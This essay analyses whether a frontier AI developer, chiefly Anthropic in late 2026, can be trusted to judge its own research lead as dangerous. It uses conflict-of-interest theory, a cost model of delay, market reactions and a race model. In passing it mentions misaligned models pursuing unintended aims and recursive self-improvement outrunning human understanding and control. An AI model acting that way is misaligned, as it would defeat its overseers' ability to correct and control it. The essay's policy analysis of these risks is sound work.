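# Conflicts of interest when an AI developer judges its own lead dangerous

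## When a developer's own lead counts as a danger

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead the field at the end of 2026, and they increasingly use their models to help build the next ones. In automated AI research, AI systems do most of that work. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when each generation of systems speeds up the development of the next. This could give one company a destabilizing lead, which is an advantage so large, or growing so fast, that it upsets the balance of power or outruns society's ability to respond.

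Developers have written this danger into their safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which model abilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the policy calls for stronger precautions. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a biological weapon. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, which are levels at which a model, without countermeasures, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

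Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have a threshold for automated research. Anthropic's covers AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security or cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". Google DeepMind's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes models that could speed up AI research to "potentially destabilizing levels". OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement as a separate category, with a level named "High", as the contents of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) show.

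A developer's finding on whether its model or its lead has crossed such a line is a self-classification, made by a company with a large stake in the answer.

### How a lead of months could grow

Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes recursive self-improvement as a loop with three stages. More capable models supply more research labour. More labour adds to the total research effort, which also includes computing power for experiments. More research effort then yields more capable models. Progress accelerates if the loop is strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

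When a company's models speed up its research, the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in ability. Suppose company B trails company A by three months on the same path, and any company whose models reach a certain level can do research twice as fast. A reaches that level first and completes six months' worth of work, measured at the old pace, before B gets there. B then speeds up too, so the companies are still three months apart, but the gap in ability has doubled. At ten times the old pace, the same three months would amount to two and a half years of progress.

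So the gap between the leader and its rivals can become alarming even if the leader's head start, measured in time, doesn't grow. The head start might grow anyway if the leader keeps its best model for its own research and spends its revenue on more computing power. But leads also shrink, because staff change employers, ideas leak, and copying a result usually costs less than discovering it.

Evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development comes mainly from one company. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, spent months examining internal data at Anthropic and concluded that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The estimate is loose, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives its range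 as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

Doubling the rate of progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's capability depends on "effective compute", which is the computing power spent on training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose, as in an example from Anthropic's policy, that each factor normally triples over some period, so that effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means 81-fold growth in the same period. If computing power still only triples, the algorithms have to contribute the other 27-fold, which means tripling three times instead of once, or three times their normal rate of growth.

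Better algorithms come from labour and experiments. Cotra assumes a simple economic model in which the two matter equally, so output rises with the square root of labour when computing power stays the same. To make algorithms improve two to three times as fast, AI must multiply research labour by about four to nine. Easy ideas also run out sooner at that pace, so Cotra's rough figure for the present is ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. The agreement is suggestive, but people estimate their own productivity poorly and the model is deliberately crude.

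It is unclear whether the acceleration will reinforce itself, and Davidson thinks it "could still go either way". Progress at Anthropic sped up although growth in its training compute did not. Davidson takes this as evidence against the most extreme sceptics, who expect extra research labour to achieve almost nothing without extra computing power. But it is consistent with a more moderate view that scarce computing power would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Such a cap would rule out a runaway process, but a three-month lead could still turn into something like a year or more of progress at the old pace.

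### Why a safe and secure model would not remove the danger

A developer's destabilizing lead could do harm even if nobody steals its model and the model does exactly what the developer asks. Discussion of advanced AI focuses mostly on the fear that someone will steal a powerful model and the fear that a model will be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend.

A developer whose AI can automate research would command something like a vast, tireless research staff that no competitor, and perhaps no government, could match. Anthropic's recommendations to the industry reflect this worry. It recommends that, once AI can automate research, a developer make a strong case that even insiders with the fullest access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. It also suggests controls that would bind everyone up to the chief executive, which would make little sense unless part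 of the danger came from the people in charge.

A developer's lead could also provoke rival states. If a government expects a foreign company to gain a permanent advantage, it has a reason to resort to theft, sabotage or force while it still can. It would be reacting to how large the lead appears from abroad, so it may act on a mistaken belief. An announcement that a company has crossed a dangerous threshold might alarm the people it was meant to reassure.

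Speed is another danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warns that unchecked recursive self-improvement could outrun the ability to understand and control AI systems, and argues that society needs time to deliberate about how it uses them. Legislatures and courts take months or years to decide. If several years of progress happen in one year, they will be making rules for models that developers have already replaced.

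A large lead might not end badly. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the world could be less safe, because the least careful companies would then determine how fast AI advances. But that argument also depends on someone correctly judging how large the lead is and what its holder can be trusted to do with it.

### The conflict of interest

The standard account of conflicts of interest comes from professional ethics. The political theorist Dennis Thompson set out a widely used version in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1993. A person has a conflict of interest when a secondary interest, such as money, tends to distort their judgement about a primary duty, such as a doctor's duty to a patient. The secondary interest need not be wrong in itself, and the person need not act in bad faith. A doctor who owns shares in a drug company has a conflict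 even if every prescription is the right one. Rules against such conflicts exist largely because outsiders can seldom tell which prescriptions the shares influenced.

A company does not ordinarily owe the public an impartial opinion on whether its product is too powerful, but frontier developers have taken on something close to that duty. Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary and says it aims to make the benefits of its models exceed their costs for the world at large. Since Anthropic has offered to weigh those costs on the world's behalf, it is fair to ask whether it is well placed to do so.

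The doctor can sell the shares, but a frontier developer has no such easy remedy because it must judge its main asset. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's planned flotation, argues that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve it. This is Mowshowitz's interpretation, and he is a critic of the company. But even on a milder reading, the research speed that might trigger the threshold is also what investors are paying for.

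The evidence is also mostly secret. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators report that they could share their main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. This is a legitimate concern, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could intensify a race. But a company protecting its business could give the same reason, and readers of the published report cannot tell which motive applied. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings relied on the redacted material. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the matter.

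Finally, a mistake would do the most harm to people who are not the company's clients. A patient can choose a doctor and ask for a second opinion, but most people exposed to a destabilizing lead have never dealt with the developer and have no say in its decisions. Its shareholders, however, would own part of the lead.

### Who leads at the end of 2026

By most public measures, Anthropic is narrowly ahead. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines results in coding, science, knowledge work and general reasoning into an Intelligence Index. Anthropic's model ranks first of 74, with a score of 65, according to the firm's page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second when it was released on 17 November, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). It scored five points more than its predecessor, which puts it at about 62, and Google's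 Gemini 4 Carbon had 60.

Developers' positions on the Artificial Analysis index change within weeks. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the current version on 27 October, Anthropic led OpenAI by 58 points to 57, and Google's best model scored 50. The best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was 12 points behind the leader.

The research group Epoch AI compiles a separate index from many benchmarks. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model shared first place, with Google close behind. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by 11 November Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, against 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but they cautioned that one score is a single data point. Still, small gaps on this index can reflect real differences. Epoch AI gives a 99% probability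 that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than an earlier Anthropic model that scored about three points lower.

The choice of test also matters. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and recursive self-improvement in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. But a model can rank first on an index and still fall short of replacing a research staff. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

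All these rankings cover publicly available models. Automated research depends on the models that developers run internally, which may be stronger and which outsiders can examine only with a company's permission. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow, so even the public evidence is becoming less helpful. Developers have a similar problem with their rivals. Anthropic can measure how fast its own research is moving, but it cannot inspect OpenAI's unreleased models, so it has to judge its lead knowing only its own position.

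### Can a self-classification be believed?

This question arose in practice in November 2026. Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. On 6 November, Cotra compared METR's published findings with the company's policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. The next day it announced that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

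In an outside review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

A developer might wait too long to call its lead dangerous, because doing so would bring costly precautions or unwelcome attention from governments. It might also do so too readily, since a warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises it and may encourage rules that burden smaller competitors more. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have drawn accusations of hype and of trying to capture regulators.

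A developer's statement about whether its lead is dangerous is informative only if it would have said something different had the facts been different. If saying "yes" would hurt the company and nobody can check, it has a reason to say "not yet" whatever its models can do, so that answer is weak evidence. A "yes" that hurts the company is more believable for the same reason. A "yes" that does it no harm and changes nothing is scarcely better evidence than a convenient "no". How far a developer's word can be trusted therefore depends on how each answer would affect it and on who else can check.

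## What a company gains and loses by calling its lead dangerous

A developer that calls its lead dangerous may have to slow down, which can reduce its revenue and let rivals gain on it. It may also earn a reputation for caution, which is valuable in itself. A short calculation shows when these private gains and losses would lead a company to the decision the public needs.

### A simple model of the decision

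Suppose a developer is deciding whether to delay its next model. Let *p* be the chance that its lead ends in catastrophe, and *r* the share of that chance that a delay would remove. The catastrophe would cause a total loss *L*, and the company would bear a share *s* of it. The delay costs the company *C*, but it may also bring a private gain *G*, because others see the company as cautious.

A delay reduces the expected loss by *rpL*. If the delay has no other costs to society, it is worthwhile whenever *rpL* > *C*. The company counts only its own share of the loss, but it also counts the gain to its reputation, so it profits from a delay when *rpsL* + *G* > *C*.

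Suppose, purely for illustration, that *p* = 1%, *r* = 0.2, *L* = $10 trillion, *s* = 1% and *C* = $2 billion. The delay lowers the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.8%, which gives society an expected gain of $20 billion, ten times the cost of the delay. The company's share of that gain is only $0.2 billion, so if *G* is zero, it does not delay.

The same figures give the level of danger above which a delay is worthwhile. This threshold is *C*/*rL*, or 0.1%, for society and *C*/*rsL*, or 10%, for the company when *G* is zero. The company's threshold is a hundred times as high because the company bears a hundredth of the loss. If the true danger lies between the two thresholds, a company that follows its own interest will carry on when it ought to stop, even if it has judged every fact correctly.

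A reputation for caution lowers the company's threshold for delaying. If *G* is $3 billion, the company delays even when *p* is zero, because the delay earns more than it costs.

| Private gain from seeming cautious (*G*) | The company delays if the chance of catastrophe is above |
|---|---|
| −$1 billion | 15% |
| $0 | 10% |
| $1 billion | 5% |
| $1.98 billion | 0.1% |
| $3 billion | no minimum: it delays even at zero |

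Society's threshold is 0.1% in every row. The company's threshold matches society's only when *G* equals (1 − *s*)*C*, which is $1.98 billion here. *G* depends on customers, investors and politicians, few of whom can measure *p*, so nothing keeps it near that value.

The model leaves out a lot, including the benefits a delay would postpone, such as new medicines. A less careful rival might also take the lead during the delay, which would shrink *r* or even make it negative. The people who run the company may also care about the whole of *L*. But the model shows what a company would do if it cared only about money.

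### How much of the loss would fall on the company

Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. Anthropic closed a funding round in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Files to Go Public* (2026), which quotes CNBC. A $10 trillion catastrophe that destroyed the company would therefore cost its owners a little under a tenth of that amount. Even then, the company's threshold in the example would be about 1%, ten times society's.

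In the prospectus it filed in October to go public, Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Victims and governments would bear whatever the company and its insurers could not pay.

The prospectus deals mainly with the company's share. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the prospectus of Anthropic's rival SpaceX. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) objects that the document has little about the risks to everyone else. A prospectus exists to inform investors, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic is indifferent to those risks. Still, Anthropic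 had to describe *sL* to investors in great detail, and no comparable rule requires it to describe *L* to the public.

The company's leaders may also believe that *p* is high. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. That estimate covers AI in general, so it can't be used as a value for *p*, which concerns a single company's lead. But an executive who thought one lead carried a risk of that size would have a selfish reason to delay, even if delaying did nothing for their reputation.

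### What a delay costs

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the sale raised $81 billion, the most of any flotation on record. The prospectus warned buyers that safety measures may slow the company's progress relative to competitors and affect revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

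Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. It puts the founders' holding company's share of the votes on most shareholder matters at 50.1%, so outside investors who disliked a delay could not simply outvote the founders, though they could sell their shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested months before the IPO that the company's public benefit status might lead some investors to value its stock lower.

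Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of *C*. Mowshowitz puts it at $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the previous quarter. If this growth came entirely from new models, and a six-week delay pushed all of it back by six weeks, revenue would be about 16% lower than without the delay, a loss of about $2.7 billion a quarter. The true cost could be smaller, since Anthropic would keep gaining customers for its existing models and lower sales would reduce running costs. It could be larger if customers left for a rival and stayed there. The $2 billion in the example is still a plausible order of magnitude.

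A delay affects a company's place in the race as well as its revenue. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the leader's models speed up its research, those weeks matter more to it than to a company working at the old pace.

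Anthropic has also made spending commitments that assume it will keep growing. EconoTimes puts its infrastructure commitments at $900.9 billion, about 27 times its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. One of them obliges it to pay SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for computing power through 2029, according to the website The State of AI. Anthropic would owe about $1.7 billion over six weeks, whether or not it was training a new model. Without a training run, the computers could still serve customers or run safety research, but such large fixed bills make slow growth harder for a company to withstand.

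Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its owners. Google reportedly holds about 14% of the company while competing with it and selling it computing power, and Amazon has invested billions. Strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares, so they could not formally block a delay, but they control the supply of computing power Anthropic needs. In a June note, the financial data firm PitchBook (2026) treated dependence on computing suppliers as a risk that would lower the share price.

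Employees also have a financial stake. Freedman observed in *Anthropic files for IPO* that the listings of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX could make many of their employees very wealthy. An engineer with $2 million in shares gains or loses $160,000 when the price moves by 8%, and some employees with such holdings test the models and help write the risk assessments. But wealth can also make it easier for employees to resign in protest.

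OpenAI's position is similar. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in late March, and in June the company announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus but warned that a listing might "be a while". A company that hopes to sell shares has reason to avoid a costly announcement just before the sale.

Anthropic may still be able to afford to wait. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand before the flotation, so a $2 billion delay would have used about 1.5% of its cash. Pausing would be harder in a bad year, and Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. A pause while revenue is growing by 45% a quarter does not show whether it would.

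### What a reputation for caution is worth

The $3 billion gain in the example is only about 0.3% of Anthropic's valuation in May. A slight improvement in how investors or business customers regard the company could be worth that much.

Recruitment is another benefit. The State of AI argues that talk of existential risk has had little downside for Anthropic and has helped it stand out from competitors. Its example is Jacob Coxon, who joined in 2026 because of the company's reputation for safety. Coxon later resigned over safety concerns. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he spoke at a protest outside the company's headquarters on the day of the flotation. A reputation that attracts employees who care about safety can therefore harm the company if those employees stop believing in it.

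*G* can also be negative. Anthropic's prospectus warns that its stance on safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) highlights this passage. The company had already experienced some of this. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, after it refused to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and the company asked the full court to rehear the case.

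The dispute was over what the military could do with the models, so it is not direct evidence of what a company loses by admitting to a dangerous lead. It does show that Anthropic has held to a principle at some loss to itself. The commentary *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* rejects the charge of hypocrisy on similar grounds, citing a "real and continuing price" that Anthropic paid for one of its safety positions in spring 2026. It asks instead whether the company will still accept such losses once it has public shareholders.

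### Declaring a danger without delaying

In the model so far, a company that admits its lead is dangerous also delays, but a company can make the admission and carry on as before. It then gets some of the gain in reputation and avoids nearly all of *C*. If the gain is positive, the company benefits from the admission whatever the value of *p*.

Outsiders can learn little from a company's declaration that its lead is dangerous if the company would probably say so either way. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the lead is dangerous. If the company would declare a danger 95% of the time when the lead was dangerous and 90% of the time when it wasn't, the declaration should raise their estimate only to about 10.5%. Now suppose that a declaration forces the company into an expensive delay, so it makes one in 80% of the dangerous cases and only 10% of the safe ones. The declaration should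 then raise their estimate to about 47%.

A delay is not always convincing either. With *G* at $3 billion and *C* at $2 billion, the company in the example would delay in both safe and dangerous cases, so outsiders could learn nothing about the danger from the delay. They therefore need to know a delay's net cost to the company, which is very small if the company was not ready to start the project anyway.

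A company that misleads investors can face legal action, which The State of AI gives as a reason to put more trust in the risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus. But the liability falls mainly on companies that leave out or play down a danger, so it does little to deter exaggeration. Exaggeration may not have been the problem in this case. Mowshowitz finds that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, treats the alignment of Anthropic's models as a fairly ordinary matter and plays down how much the company would pay for safety. Anthropic seems to have judged that investors would reward caution about AI's dangers less than its other audiences do.

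### How investors reacted to a delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares were up about 8%, at $98.85, in early trading that day, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). If the announcement caused the rise, investors must have expected the company to gain more from the delay than it lost, which would make the delay weak evidence that Anthropic had made a sacrifice.

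However, one day's movement proves very little. A rise of 8% to $98.85 implies a previous close of about $91.50. The shares had slipped below $83 the week before, so they had already risen at least a tenth before the announcement. They were also volatile, having opened on 19 November at about $111, 34% above the offer price, and lost roughly a quarter of that within days.

Investors were also reacting to more than the delay. Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus that it had held back training by more than a month, so part of the news was old. Over the preceding weekend, Nolan reports, rumours had spread that the company had found a way to defeat encryption with AI. The rumours alarmed security experts, but an investor might have taken them as a sign of a technical lead. Separating these influences would require comparing the share price with those of similar companies on the same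 day, and preferably with its movements after several other delays, but Anthropic had been public for only eleven days.

### The charge of hype and regulatory capture

Some critics believe that *G* entirely explains the warnings, because they double as advertising. In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of AI, on the same day that Anthropic released an update to its chatbot. Quartz commented that the argument might be sincere but the timing was "marketing-grade". The timing is thin evidence, because a company that constantly updates its products will often publish an essay on the day of a release.

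The charge of regulatory capture is more serious. Economists use the term when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. New rules could burden smaller competitors, and if they limited the pace of progress, they could also freeze the current ranking with the companies that supported them at the top. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that bans on Sunday alcohol sales had the support of Baptists, who objected to drinking, and of bootleggers, who wanted the trade. An AI company can have both kinds of motive, so being sincere about the danger would not clear it of the charge.

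Officials and other executives have made this charge publicly. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. The following month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused it of scaring people with dubious studies so that regulation would eliminate open models. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had earlier complained that Amodei thought AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it, which Amodei angrily denied. These critics had interests too. Meta had released open models, and Nvidia sells more chips when AI development speeds up.

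The argument resumed in September 2026, when Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed within hours, while Huang dissented and Washington called the idea a hoax. If the plan favoured Anthropic at its rivals' expense, their quick agreement is puzzling. Perhaps it would favour all the established companies over newcomers, or perhaps agreeing, like declaring a danger, required little sacrifice.

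Karpf (2026) gives the most developed version of the criticism in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Karpf, who has long studied technology executives' manifestos, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes. But Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public at the time, and Karpf concludes that Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he was not worried enough to postpone the share sale.

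Amodei had proposed outside evaluators for all frontier developers, shared rules for companies in democratic countries, and coordination with China. Karpf thinks these ideas could be good in principle, but he objects that they all benefit Anthropic, which would be free to revise them when they got in its way. In particular, Anthropic wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, so its competitors would bear most of the new cost. Karpf would rather see regulators enforce the law more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products do, as Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, has urged.

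In the model, Khan's proposal would raise *s*, the share of the loss that a company bears. That would bring the company's interest closer to the public's without anyone having to judge its motives. The proposal would work best for moderate harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns, and the worst losses from a destabilizing lead would far exceed that.

Karpf's argument is weaker as a reason to reject the proposals. A rule can benefit Anthropic and still be good, and a careful company will often be the one that already follows good practice. In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei also partly answered the complaint that he wants the industry to regulate itself. He called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for power to block both the release of models and their internal training. He also wants states to remain free to pass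 stricter laws in most areas. If Congress adopted all this, Anthropic could no longer revise the rules when they became inconvenient.

After Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, Amodei pointed out that the California safety law the company had supported exempted developers with annual revenue below $500 million, and that start-ups were among its most important customers. More broadly, he argues that a company can succeed commercially while competing on safety, and that its example raises standards elsewhere. The exemption is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush small companies, but it does not address the advantage a rule might give Anthropic over its larger rivals.

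Amodei's proposed speed limit is a better test of that advantage. He wants a legal waiting period, perhaps of 60 to 90 days, before a developer may use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. The company with the best model would give up the most research help during the wait. The limit would also slow the growth of a lead of a few months into a much larger one. A leader that cared only about extending its advantage would have good reason to oppose the limit.

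For now, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. The Straits Times attributes the difference to the pressure on developers to keep up in the race. The model supports that explanation without requiring bad faith. When Anthropic waits alone, its rivals gain on it and *C* is high, but Anthropic loses much less when the law makes everyone wait. Mowshowitz likewise takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow the frontier unless the rest of the industry does. But a company that privately expected Congress to do nothing could also recommend 90 days to everyone, since it would lose almost nothing by doing so.

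## The argument that a careful company should lead, and the evidence on biased judgement

A company that cared only about profit would want to stay ahead of its rivals. Anthropic's leaders give another reason to stay ahead. They believe AI will be safer with a careful company in front. If they are right, keeping the lead is part of their duty to the public. But the belief also gives them a motive, apart from money, to conclude that their lead is not dangerous.

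### The mission argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. Several companies and countries are able to build powerful AI, and someone will build it whatever any single company does.
2. How dangerous it turns out to be depends largely on how its builders go about it.
3. A careful company at the front can influence how the others behave, and can use its head start to work on safety.
4. Total risk is therefore lower if a careful company leads than if it falls back or never enters the race.

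Amodei (2026) gives his own version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He considers a halt to AI development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also thinks the chance of AI causing a disaster depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong.

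Amodei calls the effect of a good example the "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and they may copy its practices to avoid losing staff to it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

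Amodei gives no figures and has an obvious interest in the claim, but some evidence supports it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's first in September 2023. Governments were asking for such policies at the time, so Anthropic can't take all the credit. Still, CA23, a pseudonymous critic of Anthropic, grants in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

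A careful leader could also use its head start to pause and work on safety until its rivals have nearly caught up. CA23 infers from Anthropic's behaviour that its real plan is to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause for alignment research. Amodei, however, says the Race to the Top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The difference matters because a company can set an example from any position, but it needs a lead to pause in this way. CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month.

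Amodei admits "a real tension" in his strategy. The Race to the Top works better for the leading company, which can pull others upward with more force, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A footnote adds that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. In October he had made the case for leading more strongly, in a reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had criticised the company. He said the strategy was "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier (reprinted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

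So the strategy lowers total risk only if the good example outweighs the acceleration. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record shows it does. Nobody has measured either effect, and measuring them would mean working out how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved if Anthropic had never existed.

### When the lead itself is the danger

A careful leader is better than a careless one with the same lead. But a company deciding whether its lead has become dangerous will be in front either way, and is choosing between a large lead and a smaller one. The mission argument doesn't help with that choice, because it depends on the premise that a longer lead reduces risk when a careful company holds it, and that premise is false when the lead is destabilizing. The company's safety research will do little to reassure a foreign government that fears permanent inferiority, and the company's care gives legislators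 no extra time to respond.

Admitting the danger would also undermine the company's strategy. To shrink its lead, it would have to slow down or share what it knows. Slowing down would reduce the influence that Amodei says comes with being in front, while sharing would give powerful methods to companies it considers less careful. Someone who believed in the mission would therefore have a motive to doubt the evidence of danger even if they owned no shares.

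In Dennis Thompson's terms, the company's position in the race is a secondary interest, which its staff can easily mistake for their primary duty. In *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to act aggressively in favour of its business. Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first" (Fortune, 2026). According to Coxon, they believe no rival would act as responsibly, so their own company has the best chance of building very powerful AI safely.

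Any company can reason this way about the others, and the wish for a more careful leader has twice added a competitor to the race. In 2015 Sam Altman, who soon afterwards co-founded OpenAI, wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Six years later seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic. Former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the founders mainly felt OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology.

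In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses building a technology that threatens everyone because one expects to do it more safely than the competition. He argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility also takes on a greater one, to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He doesn't claim to know whether building the technology for that reason is right.

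Amodei accepts part of this. He now believes that the industry must slow down, and he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. The value of that promise depends on the company's ability to notice that it has been wrong.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical model of the idea that a lead leaves room for caution. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. (This *s* is unrelated to the share of a loss in the earlier calculation.) Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

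A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader's exceeds the runner-up's by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as

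*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore take precautions up to Δ/*e* and still win. In equilibrium it takes precautions at exactly that level, and once Δ reaches *e* it can be completely safe without losing.

For example, if *e* is 0.5 and the lead is 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The runner-up could win only by cutting its safety to just under 0.2. Its expected payoff would then be about 0.2, no more than the 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5) it expects if the leader wins. Doubling the lead to 0.4 doubles the leader's safety to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20%.

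This result supports the mission argument, but in the same model, believing the argument can increase the risk it is meant to reduce. If every company comes to believe that only it can be trusted, *e* rises. With a lead of 0.2, raising *e* from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk for *n* teams whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and µ. A high µ means skill matters more to the outcome than skimping on precautions. This risk depends on what the teams know.

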